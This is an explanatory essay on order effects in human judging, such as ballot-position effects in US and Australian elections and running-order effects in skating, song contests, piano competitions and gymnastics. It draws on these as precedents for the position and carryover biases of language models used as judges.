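# Order effects in human judging and elections as precedents for panels of AI judges

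## What is an order effect, and how is it told apart from a difference in quality?

An order effect is a change in a verdict caused by the order in which a judge considers the options. Researchers have looked for such effects in elections, music competitions, sport, court rulings and interviews, and more recently in language models that grade the work of other models. In one of the plainest cases, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

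The stockings were identical, so quality cannot explain the gap. Singers, candidates and written answers do differ in quality, and the strong ones are often not placed at random, so a gap between positions is much harder to interpret.

### Position and carryover

The stockings show a position effect, an order effect that depends on whether an option comes first, in the middle or last. One kind, primacy, favours the earliest options. In one round of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, everyone bakes the same dish, and the judges taste along the table without knowing who made what (blind judging). Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges favour the first dish they taste. According to a blog post on the study, *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025), that dish is 14 to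 15 percentage points more likely to finish in the top half. Another kind, recency, favours the latest options. If the shoppers worked from left to right and didn't choose until they had seen everything, as Nisbett and Wilson thought possible, their preference for the last pair was a recency effect.

Carryover is another kind of order effect, in which the item just judged, or the verdict on it, shifts the verdict on the next item, wherever the two fall in the sequence. The shift can be a contrast effect, where the verdict moves away from the previous item, or an assimilation effect, where it moves towards it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* describes an early experiment that showed contrast, in which the same mediocre essays got higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. Under assimilation, a gymnast gains a little by following a high score. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects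 in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast among divers, whereas earlier work had found assimilation among gymnasts. He suggests that judges who see two athletes as similar move their scores closer together, while judges who attend to the differences move them further apart.

### Lists and sequences

The human evidence comes from two formats. On a ballot, the voter sees every name at once, can read them in any order, go back or stop early, and makes one choice. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, model a voter who reads down the list and stops when the likely gain from considering another name no longer justifies the effort. This model allows only for an advantage to names near the top (primacy). Other scholars have proposed an advantage for names at the end (recency), because they are freshest in the mind,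 or for names in the middle. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, report that candidates in California local elections get more votes when random ordering puts them at the top.

Contest judges see the items one after another and mark each one either straight away or once everyone has finished. A judge who marks straight away must use the scale before knowing how good the field is, a difficulty that a ballot does not have. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that judges therefore avoid extreme marks early on, to leave themselves room. They describe experiments in which judges graded videos of oral exams, with the same performance shown either first or fifth in a series of six. Good performances got an A 11.5% of the time when shown fifth and never when shown first. Poor ones failed 30.6% of the time when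 shown fifth and 22.4% when shown first. Going first hurt the good students and helped the bad ones, so a researcher who averaged the two groups could easily have concluded that position made no difference.

Judges could instead wait until the end to give marks, but that requires them to remember more, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Unkelbach and Memmert cite preliminary results in which it removed the effect. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found much the same rise in marks for later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest whether judges gave marks after each performance or at the end, possibly because they form their impressions as they go along in either case.

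### Why the order has to be random

Suppose six singers deserve marks of 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and the organiser, who wants a strong finish, sends them on in that order. A fair judge gives each singer the deserved mark. The first three average 6 and the last three average 8, so anyone who has only the mark sheet sees what looks like a two-mark advantage in singing late, though there is no order effect. Now suppose a biased judge adds half a mark for whoever sings last. She gives the last singer 9.5 instead of 9, and no one can tell from her mark sheet how much of the 9.5 is due to singing last.

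Drawing lots for the singing order breaks the link between place and quality. Each singer has a one-in-six chance of each place in the order, so over many contests the singers in every place deserve 7 on average. The fair judge's marks average 7 in every place. The biased judge's marks average 7.5 in last place and 7 everywhere else, and the extra half mark can only be an effect of the place. A single draw is weak evidence because the best singer will still sing last in one contest out of six, and such accidents even out only over many draws.

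Like the invented organiser, many people who set the order in real contests give particular positions to strong contestants. Gymnastics coaches put their best performer last because they know about the effect, according to Unkelbach and Memmert. Macquarie University's *Talent show judges favour contestants who perform last* suggests that first performers may do well because producers pick a promising act to open the programme. Some ballots list the incumbent first, or the candidate of the party that won the last race for governor, as the MIT Election Lab explains, and those candidates might well have won from any position.

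The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then returned to 65% after a food break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. Kim and Park (2024), in *Order Bias in Sequential Presentation?*, list other possible causes, including whether a prisoner had a lawyer and how judges arranged their cases to manage their time. They avoid this problem by using data from a university in Seoul that randomly assigns applicants to interview slots after they arrive. Among 4,081 interviewees in one admission track and 4,022 in another, they found almost no order effect, and none large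 enough to matter for admission. Some of those interviews used preset questions whose answers the interviewers had discussed beforehand, which few contests do, so the result does not overturn the one from the baking show. It does suggest that some published order effects reflect differences between the people who went early and those who went late.

In California elections, officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a container, and the resulting alphabet fixes the order of names in the first of 80 assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom. This rotation gives different voters different orders, so each name appears in each position in about the same share of districts. Ho and Imai point out that there is still only one draw per election, so a candidate may be listed first in districts where voters happen to favor that candidate. They dealt with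 this by pooling 473 candidates from 80 races.

Random ordering does not always separate an order effect from a difference in quality, because a performer's position can change the performance itself. The order in the Queen Elisabeth music competition is random, but Kim and Park note that the orchestra may play better as the week goes on and that the newly written pieces grow familiar. A pianist on the last night may therefore perform better, and a higher mark for that better performance is not an order effect in the strict sense. This problem does not arise with names on a ballot or written answers, which stay the same in any position.

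### One judge and two equal answers

With written answers, a researcher can also show the same judge the same material in both orders, which no contest allows. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, and a judge picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. A would win 60 of 100 comparisons when it comes first, which looks like a clear lead, but only 40 of 100 when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, each answer wins 50%, which correctly reflects their equal quality. The position effect is half the difference between A's two results, or 10 percentage points. A rate of 60% is plausible, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that one language model favoured the first answer on 72% of 29 questions and another on 59%.

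Showing two answers in a fixed order can also make the worse one win. Suppose a judge with no position bias would pick answer A over answer B 55% of the time, and that being shown first raises an answer's win rate by 10 percentage points while being shown second lowers it by 10. A then wins 65% of comparisons when shown first and 45% when shown second. If B is always shown first, B wins most comparisons, while averaging over both orders gives the correct 55% for A. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) makes this objection to published comparisons that used a single order, where a position effect can't be separated from a real difference between the answers.

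Many studies report a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when only the order (or the set of accompanying items) changes. On close pairs, a high flip rate may reflect indecision more than bias. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, and his verdicts before and after the order is reversed are independent. He picks the first answer both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second answer both times with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The winner changes in both cases, so his flip rate is 52%. A judge who tossed a fair coin would have a flip rate of 50% with no position effect. Repeating the question in the same order shows how many verdicts change without a reversal. *JEV versus LLMs* reran 493 pairwise requests unchanged and got the same winner 98.6% of the time, while reversing the order changed 8.8% of verdicts in one study and 8.5% in another, so most of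 those flips came from the order.

### AI judges, panels and their formats

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score, compare or rank other things. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) notes that developers use its verdicts to rank competing models on leaderboards, choose the best of several drafts, and provide reward signals in training. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) adds the screening of grant proposals before a human panel reviews them.

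A panel of AI judges combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote or by averaging. Panels are used in the hope that the judges' separate errors will cancel, an idea that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. This gain depends on the mistakes being independent. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by language models, has three judges score each consultation and uses the middle score, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move the result far. When a judge comes from the same vendor as the model being tested, the benchmark excludes that judge and averages the other two scores.

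The format of the prompt decides which order effects are possible at all. The table takes 30 grant proposals and one judge.

| Format | What one prompt holds | Prompts needed | Where order between proposals can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | one proposal | 30 | nowhere |
| Pairwise comparison | two proposals | 435, or 870 in both orders | first or second place |
| Batch judging | all 30, with a verdict on each | 1 | place in the list, and the proposal or verdict just before |

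Judging answers one at a time, each in a fresh prompt, has no close human counterpart. A teacher who has marked nine essays cannot forget them before marking the tenth, but an AI judge carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. But it also scores each answer without comparing it to the others. According to the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), an answer that scores 5 alone may lose to one that scores 4 when a judge sees the two together.

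Pairwise comparison, which resembles a ballot with two names, is often steadier when the candidates differ only slightly, according to *EvoRS* (2026), but it takes more computation and is sensitive to order. The count of 435 assumes that every proposal is compared with every other. Skipping some comparisons is risky because an AI judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and then Z to X. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives this problem as the reason pairwise comparison takes so much computation.

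Batch judging most resembles a contest in which judges give marks after each performance. It is cheap because all the items share one set of instructions, and Li and Ding point out that it also lets the judge compare items with one another, much as a human review panel does. But it is subject to both carryover and position effects. One of Li and Ding's judges accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

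For that reason, simple rotation is not enough to balance a batch. Rotating four items gives the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each item appears in each position once, but B directly follows A in three of the four orders, and A never directly follows B. In a Williams square, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each item appears in each position once and directly follows every other item once.

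## How much does it help a candidate to be listed first on a ballot?

Being listed first on the ballot usually gains a candidate one to three percentage points of the vote. The gain tends to be larger in party primaries and in contests for minor offices. For Democrats and Republicans in general elections, it is so small that researchers disagree about whether it exists. A point or two rarely decides an election, but in California's local elections, the candidate listed first wins about one contest in ten that they would otherwise lose.

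### How many votes the top place is worth

Most early studies used ballots on which the order was not random, so the candidates near the top may have been more popular to begin with. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, avoided this problem by studying 118 Ohio races from 1992, in which officials rotated the names from precinct to precinct. They found a reliable order effect in 48% of the races, nearly always in favour of the first name. According to Ohio State University's *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, candidates did 2.33 points better on average in first place than in last, and as much as 6 points better in some races. The effect also varied by county. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, point out that it was statistically significant in 72.2% of the contests in Franklin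 County but in only 20.0% of those in Hamilton County.

Miller and Krosnick concluded that effects of this size had probably done little harm to American democracy. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, thought this was too optimistic because the Ohio races were all general elections, where many voters can look for their party. Voters can't do this in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party, and where one party dominates, its primary may be the only competitive election.

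Koppell and Steen studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary. The city rotated the names across 5,616 precincts with about 80 voters each, so each candidate was listed first in nearly the same number of precincts. Koppell and Steen added up the votes for each ballot position, regardless of which candidate held it. In the race for governor, which had four candidates, each position would have received 25% of the vote if order made no difference. The first position received 27.3%, and the other three received between 23.5% and 25.3%.

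The first position on the ballot received more votes than expected in 71 of the 79 contests. The advantage was statistically significant in only 17 of the 75 local contests, many of which were too small to be convincing alone. Across all the local contests combined, however, the first position received 47.9% of the votes rather than the expected 45.4%, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

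In seven contests the advantage of first place was larger than the winner's margin. In one of them, for a seat in Congress, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. Katz led by 3,575 votes to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first, and Weiner led by 3,729 to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first. Koppell and Steen think Katz would probably have gone to Congress if the city had put her first on every ballot.

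### From votes to seats

Counting close contests doesn't show how often ballot order decides an election, because the candidate listed first may be a sure winner or have no chance. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) gives an Australian example. King and Leigh found that in 40 of 595 contests, the estimated advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin. The winner was listed first in only five of those 40.

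Meredith and Salant compared how often candidates won from each ballot position in 7,846 California contests for city councils, school boards and community college boards from 1995 to 2008. In these contests, a random alphabet sets one order for every precinct, so nobody can compare the same candidate in two positions. The study therefore relied on the draw to spread strong candidates evenly across positions. The draw seems to have done so, since incumbents made up 35.0% of first-listed candidates, close to the 34.2% expected from a fair draw.

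In 523 of these contests, five candidates competed for two seats. If order made no difference, each candidate would have a two-in-five chance of winning, and each position would produce 523 × 2/5 = 209.2 winners.

| Position on the ballot | Winners expected | Winners observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 209.2 | 247 | +37.8 |
| Second | 209.2 | 213 | +3.8 |
| Third | 209.2 | 200 | −9.2 |
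| Fourth | 209.2 | 174 | −35.2 |
| Fifth | 209.2 | 212 | +2.8 |

Chance alone would typically move each count by about 11 (the square root of 523 × 0.4 × 0.6). The gain in first place and the loss in fourth are both more than three times that size, and the other three differences are smaller than 11. Across all 7,846 contests, candidates in the middle of the list also fell furthest short, winning about 2.5 percentage points less often than expected.

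The estimate of one in ten comes from the full set of 7,846 contests. Without an order effect, first-listed candidates would have won 50.3% of them, or about 3,950. (The figure is this high because two-thirds of the contests filled two or three seats.) They actually won 55.1%, or 4,324, which is 374 more. If being listed first never makes a candidate lose, those extra wins came from the 3,896 contests that first-listed candidates would otherwise have lost, and they make up 9.6% of those contests, or about one in ten. As a share of all contests, the extra wins come to nearly 5%.

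Freeder and colleagues used the same archive, extended to 2021 and to more kinds of office, covering 29,076 elections. First-listed candidates were 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to win, much as Meredith and Salant had found. The two studies share data, so this is not a fully independent check. The gain in votes was only 1.3 to 1.5 points, but a small gain in votes can produce a larger gain in wins when many candidates finish just short of a seat.

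In Freeder and colleagues' data, first-listed candidates averaged 33% of the vote and all others 22.9%, even though the order was random. Most of this ten-point gap comes from pooling races with different numbers of candidates. Suppose one race has two candidates and another has ten, and everyone in a race gets the same share. The two first-listed candidates get 50% and 10%, an average of 30%. Of the other ten candidates, one gets 50% and nine get 10%, an average of 14%. Comparing candidates only within races of the same size removes this false gap. When Freeder and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, the gap in their data fell to about one and a half points.

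The effect can continue after the election. Meredith and Salant found that winners listed first were 1.4 percentage points more likely than other winners to lose the next election, possibly because some of them were weaker candidates. They call this only suggestive, since winners listed first also seemed slightly more likely to run again. Freeder and colleagues cite a study by Shi and Singleton, which found that California school districts raised teachers' salaries and opened fewer charter schools after electing educators to their boards whom a random draw had listed first.

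### Does order matter for Democrats and Republicans?

The largest claimed effect comes from the 2000 presidential election in California. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy estimated that George W. Bush's share of the vote was 9.5 percentage points higher in places that listed him first on the ballot than in places that listed him last. Ho and Imai reanalysed the returns and concluded that the gap came from where Republicans lived.

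The problem is that California draws the ballot order only once per election. With seven candidates in the rotation, Bush was listed first in every seventh of the 80 assembly districts, so the estimate compares 11 or 12 districts where he was first with 11 or 12 where he was last. Groups this small can easily differ in how Republican they are, and Ho and Imai found that these did. The share of voters registered as Republicans fell from position to position in almost the same way as Bush's vote, and ballot order cannot have caused that because registration was measured before the election. When they compared the districts where Bush was first with all the others, his advantage shrank to about one point, well within the range of chance. The original comparison of first with last place also implied that Al Gore lost 4.5 points by being listed first, which would be strange if the top place helps.

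Ho and Imai also objected to the number of separate tests. If a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce one time in ten and tests seven candidates, the probability of finding at least one effect where none exists is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52, assuming the tests are independent. After correcting for this and dropping some assumptions of the original method, Ho and Imai found an effect only for Phillips and Hagelin, who each won about 0.1% of the vote.

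Their own estimates come from the pooled elections, and so from many draws. The table gives the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points, with the standard error in brackets. For primaries, the gain is a share of the party's vote.

| Candidates | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 1.89 (0.32) | 0.05 (0.46) |
| Republican | 2.16 (0.46) | −0.06 (0.53) |
| Green | 3.15 (1.16) | 0.56 (0.17) |
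| Libertarian | 6.59 (1.42) | 0.23 (0.02) |
| Nonpartisan | 3.44 (0.78) | 1.95 (0.30) |

In a general election, a quarter of a percentage point is a substantial gain for a Libertarian who might get 1% or 2% of the vote, but it won't change who wins. In 7 of 59 primaries, however, the runner-up's estimated gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin.

The estimated gains for Democrats and Republicans in general elections are close to zero, but with a standard error of about half a point, a true gain of almost one point would still fit the data. Ho and Imai's results therefore rule out a gain anywhere near 9.5 points for the average major-party candidate, but not one large enough to change the outcome of a very close race.

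Other studies suggest an effect of about that size or somewhat larger. *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, a reply to Ho and Imai, examined 402 candidates in 76 statewide California elections and reported a small effect under every method of analysis it used. King and Leigh put the gain in elections to the Australian House of Representatives at about one point. According to the MIT Election Lab, a 2024 study by Darren Grant used nearly five decades of Wyoming elections and found that laws listing the "prevailing party" first raise the favoured candidate's share by two points or more. These laws do not set the order at random, so the estimate is less reliable than one based on a random draw.

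Alvarez and colleagues are more sceptical. They studied the eight statewide contests in California's 1998 general election, controlling for differences between neighbourhoods, and found little systematic gain from first place. Where position mattered, the effect was often very small, and last place helped about as often as first. Ho and Imai's data include the same election.

Several of these researchers had also taken sides in court. Koppell and Steen's study began as research for a lawsuit that Koppell's father brought against New York State over ballot order, and Alvarez and Hasen advised the city of Compton, California, in a dispute over a mayoral election. Their findings may still be right, but the most useful evidence comes from studies that pool many draws. That evidence is consistent with a gain of zero to one percentage point for candidates with a major party's label in a general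 election. Chen, Simonovits and colleagues, in *The impact of candidate name order on election outcomes in North Dakota*, note that most studies of nearly random ballots found a benefit for earlier names, but that much of the evidence comes from a handful of states.

### Why would a voter pick the first name?

The usual explanation is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. A satisficing voter reads down the list and votes for the first candidate who meets a minimum standard, even if a better one comes later. This can be reasonable, because judging another candidate takes effort and a single vote is very unlikely to change the result. Ho and Imai's model of the effort of reading on is a version of this idea.

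Miller and Krosnick add that some people vote out of a sense of duty in contests they know nothing about. If such voters look for reasons to support a candidate, they will favour names near the top, since they think about those first. If they can think only of reasons to reject candidates, names near the bottom benefit. Koppell and Steen, who accept the same general theory, expect people to favour earlier items when they read a list (primacy) and later items when they hear one (recency), as in a telephone survey.

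Almost any theory of ballot order effects predicts that, when there is one seat to fill, the candidate listed first will get more votes than the candidate listed second. Contests for several seats allow a sharper test because each voter has several votes. Meredith and Salant derived two predictions for these contests from satisficing and found that neither held.

In 3,402 contests with at least two winners and two losers, Meredith and Salant found that first-listed candidates won 52.3% of the time and second-listed candidates 45.4%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3. The two should do equally well if voters satisfice, meaning that they go down the list and choose the first candidates they find good enough. A satisficing voter with at least two votes always considers the second candidate, because she still has a vote left after the first.

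Their other prediction is that the second-listed candidate's lead over the third will be larger in two-seat contests than in three-seat contests. With two seats, some voters will have used both votes before they reach the third name, while with three seats everyone still has a vote left. The lead was in fact 2.7 points smaller in two-seat contests, with a standard error of 2.7, so there is no sign of the expected pattern.

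Meredith and Salant looked at individual ballots from a school board election in Fullerton, California, in which people could vote for up to three candidates. Among those who voted in that contest, 66% used exactly three votes and about 25% used only one. Most of them therefore knew they had more than one vote, which weakens any defence of satisficing that assumes many voters don't. Even the single votes were not clearly mistakes, since the largest share went to the one challenger running against three incumbents. The challenger's supporters may have held back their other votes on purpose.

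They also worked out what would happen if everyone cast a single vote. Suppose a voter finds any given candidate good enough with probability *s*. The first candidate gets a share *s* of the votes. The second gets votes only from people who rejected the first, a share of (1 − *s*)*s*, and the third gets (1 − *s*)²*s*. (People who reject everyone pick the best of the field, which favours no position.) The first candidate's lead over the second is then *s*², and the second's lead over the third is (1 − *s*)*s*². If *s*² equals the observed 6.9 points, *s* is about 0.26 and the second candidate should lead the third by about 5.1 points, but the actual lead was 1.4 points.

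The first name gets a bonus that the second does not, whereas satisficing predicts a more gradual decline down the list. Meredith and Salant suggest that voters may pay most attention to the top and bottom of the ballot and least to the middle, but they did not test this. They also say that a more elaborate form of satisficing, in which the voter's standard changes while reading down the list, might fit this pattern.

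Some voters apparently consider the first candidate and accept a good one more readily than a bad one, as satisficing would suggest. If voters ticked the first box blindly, weak and strong candidates would gain equally. Meredith and Salant compared candidates at the same percentile within each ballot position, leaving out two-candidate races. Weak candidates (10th percentile) gained 1.9 percentage points of the vote from being listed first, and strong candidates (90th percentile) gained 2.9. First place also raised an incumbent's chance of winning by 2.0 percentage points more than a challenger's.

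Order can also sway votes when people treat it as information. Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, studied judicial races in North Carolina. Some races on the ballot showed the candidates' parties and others did not, and the two kinds could list the parties in different orders. Voters who assumed the order stayed the same picked the wrong party's candidate. Arlotto and colleagues estimate that 12.0% of Democratic partisans and 15.4% of Republican partisans made this mistake. The effect disappeared in judicial races that showed party labels. Because these voters used position as a clue to a candidate's party, the error could help a candidate in any place on the list.

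### When is the effect large?

Party labels appear to have the most influence on how much a candidate gains from being listed first. In Ho and Imai's data, major-party candidates gain from first place in primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, but not detectably in general elections. Nonpartisan candidates gain in both. However, the only nonpartisan statewide office was superintendent of education, so Ho and Imai could not tell whether its candidates gained because they had no party labels or because the office has a low profile. Meredith and Salant also report that in their earlier work on Ohio city councils, first place helped about as much in partisan races as in nonpartisan ones.

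The effect also seems to grow when voters know little about the candidates. In the New York primary, the advantage of first place was about 2 points for statewide offices and almost 4 for local party posts that few voters follow. Freeder and colleagues found larger effects in races for treasurer, clerk and school board than for mayor, where the effect was not statistically significant. In an experiment reported in *Moderators of Candidate Name‐Order Effects in Elections*, participants in a national internet survey read about two invented candidates, whose names appeared in varying order, and then voted for one. The effect was stronger among participants who had less information.

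Some of the evidence fits this account less well. Among offices with party labels, Ho and Imai saw no clear relation between an office's prominence and the size of the effect. Local elections held on the same day as national ones draw people who know little about local candidates, which should make order matter more. Freeder and colleagues estimate gains of 1.5 points in presidential election years and 1.1 points when local elections are held separately, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant found no significant difference either. Voting by mail gives people more time to look up candidates, which should make order matter less. Since 2012 more than half of California's voters have voted by mail, yet the effect of being listed first has hardly changed. This comparison of two periods is rough, because Freeder and colleagues did not know who had voted by mail.

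A longer list should help the first candidate more, because reading to the end takes more effort. Ho and Imai found that the effect grew roughly in step with the number of candidates. Meredith and Salant estimated an average gain of 1.5 percentage points of the vote in contests with three or four candidates and 3.4 in those with five to nine, though they warn that crowded contests may differ in other ways. In the larger archive, Freeder and colleagues found fairly similar effects in races of all sizes, so this condition is less certain than the other two.

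The size of the effect also depends on who is listed first. Among challengers and candidates for open seats, Freeder and colleagues found that non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white candidates 1.2. (They inferred race from names, which will have misclassified some people.) The difference was greatest in the most Republican counties, where non-white candidates gained about 3 points and white candidates about 1. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points, compared with just under 2.5 for a white man. One possible reason is that non-white candidates tend to raise less money and may get less press coverage, so they benefit more from a prominent place on the ballot.

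## Do skaters and musicians who perform later get better marks?

In most judged contests that researchers have studied, performers who go later get better marks, the reverse of the usual pattern on ballots. The evidence is strongest for music and figure skating. In gymnastics, performing late may help women slightly and seems to do little for men. In Olympic synchronised diving, marks fall as the event goes on, mainly because the dives get harder.

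### Figure skating

Bruine de Bruin found in 2005 that marks at the World and European Figure Skating Championships rose steadily the later a skater performed. She repeated the analysis in 2006 with a larger dataset and got the same result.

International skating competitions have at least two rounds. Officials draw lots for the order of the first round, but in the second round the skaters with better first-round scores go later. Skating late in the second round is therefore partly a sign of quality, which complicates the analysis. In the 2006 data, skaters who were drawn to skate late in the first round did better in both rounds.

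One reason may be that the draw counts twice. Suppose four equally good skaters go in the order A, B, C, D, and each later place adds 0.1 to a mark that should be 5. They score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. D leads, so D skates last again in the second round and A skates first again. The marks repeat, and D finishes 0.6 ahead of A, twice the lead from one round. Real skaters have good and bad days, which change the order, so the first draw would carry over less completely. Judges may also look more kindly on a skater they have already rated highly.

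### Song contests

The 2005 study found a similar rise in marks in the Eurovision Song Contest. Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a newspaper report that the first singer won 6% of the time between 1957 and 2003 and the last singer 13%. Over 47 contests, that is about three wins against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise in marks is better evidence because it draws on every performer, not just the winners. Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* reported that the last few competitors "overwhelmingly" end up in the winner's circle, but a 13% win rate for the last singer is far lower than that suggests.

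Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra also found that later Eurovision entrants do better. To test whether experts judge better than the public, they compared national finals that used expert juries with national finals that used a public vote, because Eurovision did not then publish separate results for juries and viewers. They found that the experts judged better. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017), in *Order effects in the results of song contests*, object that each country chooses its own system, so the two groups of finals may differ in other ways.

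Antipov and Pokryshevskaya had better data for the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, when the organisers set the order by lot and published jury and viewer results separately. From 2013 producers chose the order to make a better show. Later songs did better with viewers (a correlation of 0.21) and slightly better with juries (0.14). The jury result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the difference between juries and viewers could easily be due to chance, so these 101 performances give no real support to the idea that experts are less affected.

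The same study found clearer results in New Wave, an international contest for young pop singers, where 10 to 15 judges hold up score cards after each performance. The contest runs over three days, and the organisers set the order by lot. In 576 results from 2005 to 2016, performing last rather than first raised a singer's result by 18.6 points on a scale from 0 for the bottom rank to 100 for the top. With 16 singers on a typical day, that is about three ranks.

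The effect was no weaker on the second and third days, when the judges already knew the singers. It also remained when Antipov and Pokryshevskaya left out whoever sang first, so it is not due only to the first singer having nobody to be compared with. The correlation for 2013 was suspiciously strong, at 0.62, and excluding that year lowered the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.15. Even with 2013 included, order explained only about 3.5% of the variation in ranks.

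### The Queen Elisabeth competition

In the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, about 85 pianists compete for 12 places in the final. Officials draw the order once, before the first stage, and keep it through every later stage. The finalists play over six evenings, two per evening. Ginsburgh and Weyers (2013), in *Nominees, winners, and losers*, give the results of 11 competitions held between 1952 and 1991:

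| Final rank | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9–12 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Of the pianists who finished in the top four at the Queen Elisabeth competition, 16 played in the first half of the week and 28 in the second. If order made no difference, each half would produce about 22. Chance would typically move that number by about 3, so a shift of 6 is notable but not conclusive. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996), the first analysis of these results, found a statistically significant effect, with the best chances on the fifth day. The effect was much weaker in the violin competition.

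The table may understate the effect. If the jury also marks early pianists down in the earlier stages, they have to be a little better than late pianists to reach the final. The early finalists would then be the stronger group, and even equal results would be a sign of bias.

Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, studied the piano and violin competitions from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians ranked higher if they played later in the week, and also if they played second rather than first on the same evening. The advantage of a later day could arise because the orchestra improves during the week, but it has little time to improve between two pianists on the same evening. The jury must enter its marks each evening and cannot revise them, so the marks from the first evening set a standard for the rest.

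Other economists have used the random order to test whether a high rank itself brings a pianist work. Pianists who rank high go on to more successful careers, but this could be because they are better pianists. Ginsburgh and van Ours (2002), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, point out that the draw affects a pianist's rank but has nothing to do with ability. If pianists with a lucky draw also have better careers, the rank must be helping. For example, if late finalists ranked two places higher than early ones on average and went on to make four more recordings each, one place in the ranking would be worth two recordings, regardless of talent. Economists call a draw used this way an instrumental variable.

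An earlier version of the study, *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), reports that high scores increase later success. If this is right, a lucky draw can help a musician for years. However, the method assumes that the draw affects a career only through the rank. This would be wrong if more agents and critics attended the last evenings, or if late finalists played better and so impressed people directly. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the eleven finals included only 132 pianists and the draw explains a small part of their ranks.

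### Gymnastics and diving

The evidence from gymnastics is less consistent. One panel marks the difficulty of a routine, and another marks its execution by starting at 10 and deducting points for faults. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that scores rose through the 2009 World Championships. Gymnasts in the first session of the day, about a quarter of the total, were at a disadvantage.

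Rotthoff looked again at the 2013 championships in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*. Gymnasts who performed later again seemed to get higher execution marks, but the advantage disappeared once he accounted for the difficulty of their routines. He suggests that judges may have learned of the earlier research and changed their habits, or that the effect was absent by chance.

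Both datasets come from qualifying rounds, where Rotthoff treats the order as random. Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021) argue in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* that coaches could still choose who went when. Some gymnasts also have no reason to do their best in these rounds, because they are sure to qualify or are saving themselves for another apparatus. Joustra and colleagues therefore used only finals, where officials draw lots for the order. They checked the draw by comparing each gymnast's place in the final's running order with their qualifying rank, and found an average correlation of zero.

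The data cover 1,434 gymnastics routines from 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. Each later place in the performance order raised a woman's execution score by 0.044 standard deviations (standard error 0.018), or 0.01 to 0.03 points depending on the apparatus and the period. On the floor, performing three or four places later would make up about a tenth of the usual gap between gold and bronze. In the balance beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor, who performed second, tied for third with Aly Raisman, who performed last. Raisman won the bronze on her higher execution score.

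For men, the estimate was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.015. The gap between the men's and women's estimates is 0.038, with a standard error of about 0.023, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's marks leave more room for bias because they include artistry, for which judges can deduct up to one point on the beam and two on the floor. Alternatively, women may do better when they know what score they need, while men may gain from the same information but lose as much to nerves.

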